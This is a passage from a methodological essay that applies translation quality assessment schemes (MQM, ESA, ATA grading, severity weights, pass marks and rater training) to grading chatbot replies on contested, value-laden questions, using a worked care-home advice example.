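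For each set of weights, they drew 10,000 artificial test sets by picking segments at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They counted how often the ten systems ranked in exactly the same order as on the real test set. Weights of 5, 1 and 0.1 gave the best combined result, with the same order in 39% of the test sets for German and 28% for English. These weights also gave a ranking close to the one from the professionals' overall scores.

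This procedure finds weights that make a ranking repeatable. It can't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one, so it gives a developer no reason to use the same weights for advice about care homes.

#### Raters with the same total

The professionals still differed in strictness. Their average scores were up to about 20% above or below the mean for German, and 30% for English. Two of the German raters had nearly the same average, 1.79 and 1.76 points per segment, but their points were split differently among types of error. The first averaged 0.82 points for accuracy and 0.63 for faults outside accuracy and fluency, often awkward style. The second averaged 1.21 for accuracy and 0.32 for those other faults, and hardly ever marked awkward style.

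The two raters had similar totals but different breakdowns. This may be partly because they didn't mark exactly the same documents, but they may also have had different ideas of what matters in a translation.

### The neutral severity

Freitag's raters had a third level of severity, neutral, for "purely subjective opinions about the translation". A neutral mark has a span and a category like any other, but its weight is zero, so a rater who would have preferred "put off" to "postponed" can record this without lowering the score.

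Neutral marks would let a developer record raters' objections to value-laden answers without contested ones affecting the grade. But Rater 2 thinks that putting the carer first (P2) wrongs the mother, and wouldn't accept that this is merely an opinion, like a preference for one verb over another. If the developer told raters to mark every moral objection as neutral, the scores would agree better only because the objections no longer counted.

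A narrower use seems safer. Raters could mark something as neutral if they would have written it differently but wouldn't ask anyone to change it. Rater 2 could use it for a slightly brisk opening sentence but would still mark P2 as an error.

Some translation schemes have no neutral level for errors. One example is the framework from Transius, a center for legal translation at the University of Geneva. It penalizes a repeated error only once, which could be useful when grading chatbots, since they often repeat their main advice at the end of a reply.

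### The trouble with long lists

A longer list of categories gives more detailed results, but raters find it harder to use. Lommel's annotators often couldn't choose between "mistranslation" and "terminology", and Phelan found similar confusion with an earlier version of the ATA framework. She asked ten experienced translators to grade a student's Spanish translation of an English court judgment. Two were ATA graders, and the other eight had no training in the framework.

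One assessor thought that "mistranslation", "misunderstanding" and "false friends" overlapped so much that they should all come under terminology. Another noticed that faulty syntax and punctuation can together make a paragraph incoherent, so a grader could penalize the same problem under three headings.

The assessors disagreed even in categories that sound factual. They deducted between 0 and 8 points for additions and between 0 and 12 for omissions. Where the judgment said "this country", the student added "Great Britain" in brackets. The student also converted a sum in pounds to euros. One assessor approved of both additions as helpful to the reader, but the two ATA graders deducted points for the conversion. All the assessors could see the additions, but they disagreed about whether a translator should make them.

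W3C advises organizers to check as few types of error as they can while still meeting their users' needs. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) removed error types altogether in *Error Span Annotation*.

### ESA: marks without categories

ESA annotators mark each problem only as minor or major. If the translation leaves something out, they mark a "missing" tag at the end. They then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe some points on this scale. For example, a score of 33 means that the translation preserves some of the meaning.

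Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations by twelve programs and one human, taken from WMT's 2023 campaign. Bilingual speakers did one round of ESA and translators did another. Ten MQM specialists, hired at twice the hourly wage, marked errors in the same translations. The researchers then compared the results with MQM grades that WMT had already collected.

| | ESA | New MQM grades |
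|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM grades | 74 of 78 | 74 of 78 |
| Typical time per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Correlation between different annotators' scores | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Correlation with the same annotators' scores two months later | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Deliberately planted errors that annotators marked | 56% | 76% |

ESA ranked the systems as well as MQM did and took less time. WMT's older method, which gives an overall score without marking errors, put 69 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order. Agreement between annotators is harder to compare, because the two sets of MQM grades came from different software, while both sets of ESA grades came from the same software. The study also covers only one language pair.

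The researchers planted the errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. ESA annotators failed to highlight 44% of these errors, although they gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. They often seem to have noticed that something was wrong and lowered the score without marking where. ESA may therefore work well for scoring translations but be less reliable for listing their errors.

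When Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the ESA marks alone, they got 70 pairs in the same order, about as many as without any marking. One reason is that the number of marks can differ from the number of mistakes. A program translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for putting something in. The annotator had to mark two words for this one mistake because German splits the verb, but the annotator's overall score of 70 could take this into account. A formula also doubles the penalty for a text that is twice as long but has the same rate of errors.

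#### Missing and inconsistent marks

MQM's lists of faults aren't very reliable either. WMT's original annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new specialists marked 0.53 in the same translations. When the new specialists repeated their work two months later, their marks overlapped with their earlier ones in only 29% of cases, and in 12% they also chose the same category and severity.

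*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* also found limited overlap between human annotators' marks in WMT's 2023 data. The F1 score was at most 0.51, where 1 would mean the annotators had highlighted exactly the same text. In 2024, WMT's annotators, using ESA, marked only 21% of the errors that the professional translators in Popov and colleagues' study found.

Developers should therefore be careful about what they infer from an unmarked sentence. If Rater 3 doesn't mark P2, Rater 3 may agree with the advice or may have been tired. Asking raters to confirm that they don't object to a passage others marked would distinguish the two.

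#### Half a million marks without reasons

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT adopted ESA that year. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses the human evaluation data from WMT's 2026 campaign to check machine-made reference translations. The data contain 561,481 error marks by 383 annotators on the output of 48 systems, about 49% of them major and 51% minor. The data format has a field for each error's category, but it is always empty.

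Translation raters can reasonably save effort by marking errors without classifying them. Kocmi and colleagues point out that someone can classify the marks later if necessary, and a bilingual reader who compares the marked words with the original can usually see what is wrong.

That often won't work with a value-laden answer. Raters 1 and 2 might both highlight "your wellbeing comes first", and nobody could tell from the highlighting that Rater 1 was defending the mother's right to choose while Rater 2 was defending a daughter's duty to her. ESA can rank translation programs well without error categories, but the categories are the part of MQM that a developer most needs for contested advice.

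### Naming the norm behind each mark

W3C defines an error as the violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications", so every mark depends on a rule. Translators can usually leave the rule unstated because it comes from grammar, the original text or the brief. A rater who marks P2 also relies on a rule, but the other raters may not accept it.

A scheme for grading value-laden answers should therefore have raters name the norm that each marked passage breaks. This is an inference from translation quality assessment, and no one seems to have tested it. Some norms would be widely shared, such as accuracy about the law, and others would belong to one framework, such as a child's duty to a parent.

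Suppose the three raters mark the care-home reply this way, using the brief and MQM's weights of 5 and 1. Rater 1 now knows that the daughter is exhausted, accepts that her health matters, and objects to P2 only because it ignores what her mother wants.

| | Rater 1 (autonomy) | Rater 2 (family duty) | Rater 3 (carer's health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: false legal claim | Major: wrong about the law | Major: wrong about the law | Major: wrong about the law |
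| P2: the carer's wellbeing comes first | Minor: ignores the mother's wish | Major: neglects a daughter's duty | No error |
| P3: no mention of home care | Major: hides the option that would respect the mother's wish | Minor: omits content the brief requires | Minor: omits content the brief requires |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **6** |

Raters 1 and 2 reach the same total for different reasons, much as the two German raters did. A developer who saw only the totals could easily conclude that Raters 1 and 2 share a standard and that Rater 3 is lenient.

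The developer can also use the marks to predict how a change to the reply would affect each rater's total. Correcting the legal claim is the obvious first step, because it would lower all three totals by 5, to 6, 6 and 1. After that, the raters' priorities differ. Adding a paragraph on home care would lower Rater 1's total to 1 but leave Rater 2's at 5. Rewriting the advice to satisfy Rater 2 instead would lower Rater 2's total to 1 but leave Rater 1's at 5, and Rater 3 might then mark the new advice as an error.

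#### Who writes the list of norms?

Whoever writes the list decides which objections are easy to make. If it included respect for a person's wishes but not duty to family, Rater 2 would have to use a category such as "other". Phelan's study suggests that many raters wouldn't bother. The student had translated the names of courts and laws inconsistently, a fault that fitted only under "other". Only one of the ten assessors used that category, and for something else.

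Kocmi and colleagues describe ESA as more "descriptive", because it lets annotators express their own views of what is wrong, and MQM as more "prescriptive", because everyone using its categories is expected to adopt the same view. For value-laden answers, a developer could begin descriptively, by having raters highlight a passage and write the norm it breaks in their own words. Someone could then group these norms into a list for later rounds. The first round would be slow, but less likely to leave out a framework the developer hadn't thought of. Raters could skip the explanation for plain errors of fact.

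Two of MQM's rules would need to change. When several errors affect the same words, MQM raters mark only the most severe, but one piece of advice can break two norms, and a developer would want to know about both. MQM raters also mark omissions in the source text, but a chatbot's reply has no source text. ESA's "missing" tag would work better for P3. Raters could use it when a reply leaves out something the brief requires, or when an omission breaks a norm they can name. Without that limit, they could keep listing omissions indefinitely, since any reply leaves out most of what it could have said.

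### Tone, merit and overall judgment

Some faults belong to an answer as a whole. The psychiatrist who worried that a cold reply would make a user close the chat might not have been able to highlight a single cold sentence. MQM's term for features of a whole text, such as coherence, is "extrasegmental", but graders still tend to mark them on particular words. Under ATA's rules, for instance, a grader who finds a text hard to follow marks the individual pronoun or conjunction that causes the trouble. A rater could likewise mark the coldest sentence in an answer, but anyone reading the marks might then think that rewriting that sentence would fix the tone.

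Lists of errors also record little about what a text does well. ATA lets graders award up to three quality points for exceptional translation, but six of Phelan's ten assessors awarded none. Overlooking strengths matters more for chatbots than for translators, who can't usually avoid errors by refusing to translate. A chatbot reply such as "This is a personal decision, and only you can make it" would give raters very little to mark, and could beat a long, helpful reply with two minor errors. Dividing the error score by the number of words, as in J2450, would instead let a chatbot improve its score by adding harmless sentences.

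The total can also conflict with the rater's judgment of the whole translation. In Phelan's study, only three assessors passed the translation under the framework, but six considered it acceptable for professional use, at least after some changes. Some of the six took the circumstances into account. One pointed out that the English judgment would remain the official version, and another that a client in a hurry would probably have to accept the translation.

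Marking errors sometimes changed that judgment too. Both ATA graders thought the translation pretty good when they first read it, but after marking it they decided that its many small errors made it unusable. They may have found problems that a client would eventually have found too, or they may have overlooked how well the text worked for an ordinary reader. The study can't show which. It also can't show how common such conflicts are, because it used a single translation and mostly untrained assessors.

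In WMT's 2025 data, the number of errors that human annotators marked correlated at −0.69 with their overall scores, according to Kanojia and colleagues. The two are closely related, but annotators evidently also considered severity and perhaps other things they hadn't marked. This is a reason to ask for an overall judgment after the marking, as ESA does. For the care-home reply, that judgment would again depend on the rater's framework, but the marks would help explain it.

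### Grading the argument

Malcolm Williams, a Canadian translation scholar, thinks that counting errors makes graders focus on the wrong level of a text. Williams (2001), in *The Application of Argumentation Theory to Translation Quality Assessment*, objects that such methods concentrate on small samples and on units below the sentence. In a 2004 book, he argues that graders end up looking at fragments instead of the key messages of the original. For example, a translator could get every term in a report right and still lose an "unless" that its recommendation depends on.

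His alternative is to grade how well a translation conveys the original's argument. He takes his scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into six parts. The care-home reply could be analyzed like this, assuming that it ends up recommending the move:

| Part of the argument | Meaning | In the care-home reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The daughter should move her mother into a care home |
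| Grounds | The facts offered in support | The daughter is exhausted, and the law lets her decide (P1) |
| Warrant | The principle that connects the grounds to the claim | The carer's wellbeing comes first (P2) |
| Backing | Support for that principle | None |
| Qualifier | How certain the claim is | None |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim would not hold | None, though help at home might make the move unnecessary (P3) |

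The table contains the three faults the raters marked, but it also shows how they are connected, whereas a list of errors treats them as separate deductions. P1 is more than a stray factual error, because without it the daughter has no power to carry out the advice. P3 matters because help at home might relieve her exhaustion, which is the main reason for the move.

The raters' disagreement is about the warrant. Rater 1 and Rater 3 could both accept this analysis and still disagree about P2, but they would at least know they were disagreeing about a principle. They might also agree that a reply that relies on a contested principle should give some backing for it or state its conclusion less confidently. They could apply that standard whether or not they like the advice.

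The method has some difficulties. Williams can compare a translation's argument with the original's, but a chatbot's reply has no original, so raters would have to judge whether the argument is good in itself. They could also disagree about what the argument is, especially when a reply's principles are only implied. And many value-laden answers contain little argument. If the daughter wrote back to say that her mother had died, she would probably not need a reply with sound grounds and a well-supported warrant.

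## Severity weights and pass marks

When the raters marked the care-home reply by naming the norm behind each error, Raters 1 and 2 each gave it 11 penalty points and Rater 3 gave it 6. A developer can't tell from these totals whether the reply is good enough to use. Someone must first decide how many points each kind of error should carry, how to allow for the length of the text, and how many points are too many.

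### From penalty points to pass or fail

Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, explain how MQM's designers turn marks into a verdict. Besides the familiar weights of 0, 1 and 5 for neutral, minor and major errors, their default scheme has a weight of 25 for critical ones. Organizers can also give each type of error its own weight, so that errors of accuracy cost more in a contract and errors of style cost more in an advertisement. The grader adds up the points and adjusts for length:

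penalty per 1,000 words = total points × 1,000 / number of words

raw score = 100 − (penalty per 1,000 words) / 10

In their main example, the client tolerates 10 points per 1,000 words, which means ten minor errors or two major ones, so the pass mark is 99. A client for legal translation might tolerate only 5 points (99.5), and a client for technical help pages 28 (97.2). Because people find such similar scores hard to use, Lommel and colleagues stretch the scale:

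calibrated score = 100 − (penalty per 1,000 words) × (100 − chosen pass mark) / (tolerated points)

Suppose a client tolerates 20 penalty points per 1,000 words and wants a pass mark of 85. A translation with 15.6 points per 1,000 words then scores 88.3 instead of 98.44. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which translations pass.

If the care-home reply is 300 words long, the three raters' points work out as follows:

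| Penalty per 1,000 words | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 36.7 | 36.7 | 20 |
| Reply with the legal claim (P1) corrected | 20 | 20 | 3.3 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, all three raters fail the original, and only Rater 3 passes the corrected version. With a tolerance of 28, Rater 3 also passes the original, and all three pass the corrected version. The raters' marks are the same at both tolerances, so the developer's choice of tolerance determines whether their disagreement affects the verdict.

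### The pass mark in a certification exam

Under ATA's *Grading Procedure*, a passage passes if it has 17 or fewer error points. Candidates translate two passages and need a pass from both graders on each. Every passage has about 250 words, so graders don't need to adjust for length.

Graders give each error 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. According to ATA's *Into-English Grading Standards* (2017), the points for an error of meaning depend on how much it harms the translation's usefulness for the purpose stated in the candidate's instructions. Graders find this hard to judge. One of the ten assessors in Phelan's study couldn't tell a one-point error of meaning from a two-point one. Their totals for the same translation ranged from 9 to more than 45. Three of them passed it, one with a total of 17, which was one point short of failing.

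Phelan doubts that a translation with 17 points differs much from one with 18. Any pass mark has this problem, but ATA needs one. It describes its standard as "obvious competence with some room for growth", which is a judgment about what clients may expect of a certified translator. The 18-point cutoff makes that judgment easier to apply but doesn't justify it.

Graders reserve 16 points for an error that makes the text unusable, yet a passage with only that error would pass. This may hardly matter in practice, because a speaker named Mikkelson, in certification advice from ATA, reports never having seen a 16-point error and warns candidates about small errors that add up. But a chatbot's developer may worry most about rare, grave errors, and a points total is a poor safeguard against them.

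### Short replies and small samples

A fixed tolerance per 1,000 words is harsh on short texts. At 10 points per 1,000 words, a 300-word reply is allowed only 3, so one major error fails it. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who found such a tolerance too lenient on long texts. The buyer would fail a single page for one major mistranslation, but would rather fail a seven-page text at three or four than at seven. Lommel and colleagues think readers become more alert to errors as they notice more of them, so they propose a curve on which the number of tolerated errors rises more slowly than the length of the text.

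They also warn against judging quality from small samples. A stable score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. They consider error counts from samples under about 250 words unusable unless the sample is the whole text. For such samples they recommend statistical quality control, which factories use to accept or reject a batch after inspecting a few items. It gives the probability of rejecting a good batch and the probability of accepting a bad one.

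A rater normally reads the whole of a chatbot's reply, so grading a single reply involves no sampling, although the rater may still miss errors. Sampling becomes a problem when a developer wants to judge the chatbot as a whole. Eleven or twelve replies of 300 words would reach 3,400 words, but if they were all about care homes, they might repeat the same legal mistake. The statistics assume that errors occur independently, which Lommel and colleagues admit is untrue of real texts. For a chatbot, the number of different questions probably matters more than the number of words.

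### Why weights are value judgments

Suppose two more replies answer the daughter's question. Reply C is clear and kind but makes a major error by saying that the council pays for home care however much money her mother has. Reply D gets this right but has seven minor errors, such as a brusque opening and a confusing sentence.

| Cost of a major error | Reply C | Reply D | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
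| 5 points | 5 | 7 | C |
| 7 points | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| 10 points | 10 | 7 | D |

Changing the severity weight can reverse the verdict even when every mark stays the same. The weight sets how many small faults are as bad as one serious one, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Someone worried about the family's savings might choose 10, while someone worried that a brusque reply would discourage the daughter from seeking help might choose 5.

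Adjusting for length can also reverse the verdict. If Reply C has 150 words and Reply D has 300, then at 5 to 1 Reply C has 33 points per 1,000 words and Reply D has 23. The developer would have to decide whether a serious error is worse for the user in a short reply or a long one.

The usual weights are partly conventional. Lommel and colleagues give 25 as the default for a critical error, while *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's suggested weight as 10. Freitag and colleagues chose a ratio of 5 to 1 because it made rankings repeatable.

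An institution that Lommel and colleagues quote used a more promising method. Its evaluators had been marking errors but accepting or rejecting each translation on their overall impression. They sometimes rejected a translation with two or three errors and accepted another with twenty. The institution calculated how many errors, on average, made a translation unacceptable, and chose the weights that came closest to reproducing this threshold. It then tested the weights on new translations and asked the evaluators whether the scores matched their impressions.

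This at least ties the weights to what evaluators consider acceptable. But an average across frameworks might again suit nobody, so for value-laden answers, fitting the weights separately for each framework would be better.

### Do competing severity standards coexist?

Raters may apply different standards of severity without anyone noticing. Iakivchuk (2026), in *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, looked for such standards in 34,192 machine-translated segments that professional evaluators had graded. Each segment had one label for its worst error: none, minor or major (which included critical). The experiment had four steps:

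1. Train a language model, Model A, on about 30% of the segments to predict their labels.
2. Run Model A on another 55% and divide these into a "stable" part, where its prediction matched the label, and an "unstable" part, where it didn't.
3. Train Model B on segments from the stable part and Model C on segments from the unstable part.
4. Test both models on new segments from each part, and all three models on the remaining 15% of the data.

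The table gives the share of labels that each model predicted correctly.

| | Stable part | Unstable part | Remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | | | 0.617 |
| Model B | 0.913 | 0.208 | 0.625 |
| Model C | 0.152 | 0.534 | 0.283 |

Iakivchuk concludes that the data contain severity standards that are each coherent but mutually incompatible. That may be true, but much of this pattern would appear even if every evaluator shared one standard and sometimes made mistakes. All the labels in the stable part match Model A's predictions, so Model B learns to reproduce those predictions. In the unstable part, Model A's predictions are wrong by definition. A perfect copy of Model A would therefore score 1 on the stable part and 0 on the unstable part.

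Iakivchuk replies that Model C also fails on the stable part, which it shouldn't do if the division reflected only Model A's bias. But Model C learned from segments where Model A's answer was always wrong, so it could have learned only to avoid that answer. This would leave two of the three labels, and a random choice between them would be right about half the time, close to Model C's 0.534. Avoiding Model A's answer would also make Model C fail on the stable part, where that answer is always right.

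The experiment can't distinguish competing standards from ordinary mistakes, and the data don't identify the evaluators. If the data did identify them, competing standards should be visible as patterns in each evaluator's labels. A strict evaluator's labels should often land in the unstable part and mostly differ from the model's predictions in the same direction, such as "major" where Model A predicted "minor". A model trained on one evaluator's labels should also predict that evaluator's later labels better than it predicts a colleague's. Mistakes would be more evenly spread among evaluators, who would often correct them on a second look. For a fair comparison, the evaluators would need to grade the same segments, or at least similar ones, because an evaluator given harder texts could look stricter.

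### Who finds unsafe content severe?

Studies of unsafe AI content often record who gave each rating. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images on a five-point scale. The raters came from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Agreement among all the raters was low (0.24), and in most groups people agreed with one another barely more than with people outside the group.

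These group differences are small, but they can change a verdict. The researchers simulated a safety check in which five raters from one group and five from outside it scored each image, and an average above a threshold meant "unsafe". Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6%) that other raters passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, since the researchers had chosen images on which earlier raters disagreed.

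Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the same ratings to test whether a higher score from a group meant a more severe violation. When the reference was trained raters' verdicts, scores from Latinx and East Asian groups corresponded least to severity, although these groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did. When the reference was the other participants' ratings, Black groups' scores corresponded least. Which group seems to misjudge severity therefore depends on whose ratings researchers use as the reference.

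Experts can differ in the same way. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four raters with both professional expertise and experience of disability graded the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5. The raters' median grades ranged from 2 to 4, but they put the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), so their disagreement looks largely like an offset.

Two of the four then judged each of 525 chatbot replies as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143. Agreement was among the highest for physical harm and lowest for pity (a kappa of 0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. These two kappas are imprecise because each category had only about 30 replies. The same offset could also explain some of the disagreement, since it still affects the choice between safe and harmful.

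Kim and colleagues rated each prompt's severity on three scales, for urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person, and did not combine the ratings. The ratings can differ, since dangerous advice may be legal and denying someone the right to vote may cause no physical danger. With a single severity level, each rater would have to weigh the three factors privately.

### Letting each framework set its own weights

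A developer can at least make the weights public. Raters who share a framework could also set their own, and the developer could recalculate the results to see whether the verdict survives. No one seems to have tried this with value-laden answers, but the calculation is easy. When one reply has more major errors and the other more minor ones, the verdict changes at:

weight of a major error = (difference in minor errors) / (difference in major errors)

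For Replies C and D this is 7 / 1, or 7. The developer could then report that Reply C is better unless a major error counts for more than seven minor ones, which is more informative than reporting that C won. If one reply has more errors at both levels, it scores worse whatever the severity weights are.

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) includes a check of this kind. It compares machine systems with 26 human performances of simultaneous interpreting between English and Chinese. The table gives the number of human performances that three of the systems beat on one text under different weights.

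| Major to minor | System B | System E | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| 5 to 1 | 21 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 to 1 | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Major errors only | 15 | 10 | 6 |

System B comes first and System C last under every weighting. System E beats most of the humans at 3 to 1 and 5 to 1, but not in the other two rows. A developer with similar results could rely on the ranking but treat the pass mark as unsettled.

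The members of each framework should set its weights before seeing the results, or they could choose numbers that make their favorite reply win. Raters who know the weights could also get the total they want by calling a minor error major. Above all, weights can't represent a disagreement about whether something is an error. Rater 3 doesn't mark the advice about the carer's wellbeing (P2) as an error, so no weight can make it count in Rater 3's score. The test therefore needs each framework's own marks as well as its own weights.

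### Errors that fail an answer outright

In many translation schemes, a single critical error fails the text, however good the rest is. Lommel and colleagues define a critical error as one that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm. Freitag and colleagues left this level out of their version of MQM because its meaning depends on context and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. A developer whose chatbot gives medical or legal advice can't leave it out as easily, because a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

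Even when physical danger is involved, people may agree that a subject is grave and still disagree about whether a particular reply to it is dangerous. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings to requests involving direct dangers, such as harm to children or self-harm, than to those involving psychological or social harm. But they disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harm, including a question about which objects the academic literature most often reports in cases of self-harm. The replies that the psychiatrists disagreed about most were also mainly about suicide and self-harm.

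False statements with grave consequences seem to be better candidates. If a reply gave the daughter a dangerously wrong dose for her mother's heart medicine, all three raters would presumably fail it, since poisoning the mother is unacceptable under each of their frameworks. The false legal claim (P1) might also qualify if the daughter could act on it and move her mother unlawfully.

A broader rule, such as "no advice that puts a life at risk", is less neutral than it sounds. A reply that helps a Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion may put a life at risk, but a rater who puts autonomy first could consider it very good. The mention of "reputational harm" in MQM's definition also needs care, because a developer could use it to fail replies that help the user but embarrass the company.

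A critical category, like a line in the brief, can settle a contested question by definition. If the developer listed "putting a carer's needs above a competent adult's wish" as critical, the care-home reply would automatically fail under P2. Rater 3's view would no longer count, and no other framework's weights could offset the failure.

One safeguard would be to agree on the list of critical errors before grading, describe each error as a specific act, and include only those that representatives of every framework accept. Raters could still mark other errors as major, using each framework's own weight. But the representatives of any one framework could veto an entry, so the list might omit a danger that most experts consider grave. The developer could still block replies containing that danger, but should record this as company policy and keep it separate from the raters' grades.

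## Choosing and training raters

Weights and pass marks help little if the raters miss the errors. When Freitag and colleagues re-graded WMT's 2020 campaign, much of the change in the rankings seemed to come from hiring professional translators as raters. Researchers had begun calling for qualified raters two years earlier, during a dispute about whether a machine could translate as well as a person.

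### The human-parity dispute

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Under the paper's definition, a machine reaches human parity if people's scores for its translations don't differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same texts.

Their raters were bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round. A rater saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation, without the surrounding text, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. To remove differences in strictness, the researchers converted each score to a z-score:

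z = (score − the rater's average score) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

A 75 therefore counts as a good score from a rater who averages 60 and a poor one from a rater who averages 80. Over three rounds with the same sentences, the best machine system averaged 69.0 before this conversion, and a new translation from a professional vendor averaged 68.5. The human translation that WMT had been using as its reference averaged 62.1.

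Parity defined this way is easier to reach with less perceptive raters. Scores may fail to differ because the translations are equally good or because the raters can't tell them apart. Hassan and colleagues guarded against carelessness by including deliberately damaged translations and excluding workers who didn't notice them. But a worker could easily pass that check and still miss a subtle mistranslation.

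Two other groups then had new raters compare the same translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Four of them saw the Chinese original and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better. Four others saw only the translations and judged which was better English. Everyone rated single sentences and whole articles.

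| What the raters saw | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Chinese and English, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English only, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English only, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The preference for the human translation was statistically significant in every row except the first. Hiring professionals was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result on accuracy. They also needed to see the context, because they too found no clear difference in isolated sentences. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one of those sentences couldn't have noticed the inconsistency.

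*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of expertise more directly. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, all bilingual, ranked the human translation and the machine translations from Microsoft and Google. They worked through each article in order and could see the neighboring Chinese sentences.

On articles first written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on a scale calculated from the rankings. The researchers put it 0.38 points ahead, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more closely (a kappa of 0.254, against 0.130 for the researchers).

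This evidence is only suggestive because there were just five raters. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English, so native language could explain part of the gap. The professionals were better at telling the translations apart, but their kappa of 0.254 is still low, and they disagreed about many individual sentences.

Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and on those sentences the machine scored slightly higher than the human, though not significantly.

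The critics jointly wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which recommends using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents and testing only on texts first written in the source language. WMT had adopted the last two changes in 2019. An English-to-Czech system that had scored higher than the human translation in 2018 scored lower than it under the new rules.

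According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), WMT last had crowd workers score translations without seeing the source text in 2022, and now uses professional translators who see it.

Machine translations did eventually overtake WMT's human translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the WMT campaigns in which expert raters marked errors under MQM. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. The critics' methods made the comparison more sensitive, but they didn't guarantee that the human translation would win.

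Raters of AI answers probably need context just as much. A chatbot might tell the daughter in its first reply that her mother has the right to decide, and in its third that the daughter does. Someone grading only the first reply would miss the contradiction. Professional knowledge should help raters notice the false legal claim (P1) and perhaps the missing mention of home care (P3). But the translators' advantage was in noticing faults that a colleague could confirm by looking at the Chinese. It gives no reason to think that professionals are better judges of whether the carer's wellbeing comes first (P2).

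### Selection, practice and monitoring

Organizers usually screen raters before rating starts. Läubli and colleagues accepted only translators with at least three years' experience and good reviews from clients, and RATE's raters had to pass an editing test. The raters in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) were professional translators who regularly mark errors under MQM. For the care-home question, an entry test could require candidates to use the relevant law to find a false statement in a reply, and to apply a brief correctly. It shouldn't cover whether the carer's wellbeing comes first, because the developer would then be selecting raters by their values.

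Raters also need guidelines, preferably with examples. Läubli and colleagues gave their raters no guidance on how serious different errors were, and they think this partly explains the low agreement between raters (kappas of 0.13 to 0.32). Raters also interpreted "no preference" differently. One rater used it for none of the 50 articles and another for 15. An example of a tie could have reduced that difference without telling raters which translation to prefer.

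Practice items show whether raters have understood the guidelines. The software that WMT uses for its 2026 campaign, described in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), supports interactive tutorials and attention checks, and lets organizers follow each rater's progress, time and success on the checks during the work. Läubli and colleagues made their attention checks by shuffling most of the words in one of the two translations. They excluded a rater who did badly on the checks and hired a replacement.

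An attention check has to contain a fault that nobody could defend. In the care-home example, the check could be a reply about choosing a nursery school. A reply that urged the daughter to ignore her own health would be a bad check, because a rater who puts family duty first might approve of it and so fail.

Läubli and colleagues point out that raters may also improve with practice or get worse as they tire. A developer can check for this by repeating some early items near the end without telling the raters. If a rater's verdict on P1 changes, the rater probably missed something one of the two times. A change on P2 could also be inattention, but the rater may have thought about the question in the meantime, so it makes sense to ask the rater why.

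Zouhar and Kocmi warn that if raters take the next item from a common pool, a pessimistic rater can happen to rate one system more often than the others and lower its score. Organizers can avoid this by assigning the items in advance. It also helps if no single person supplies much of the data. According to Kanojia and colleagues, the busiest annotator in WMT's 2026 campaign contributed only 3.8% of the annotations. By comparison, each rater in the psychiatrists' study contributed a third.

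### Clinicians who agreed

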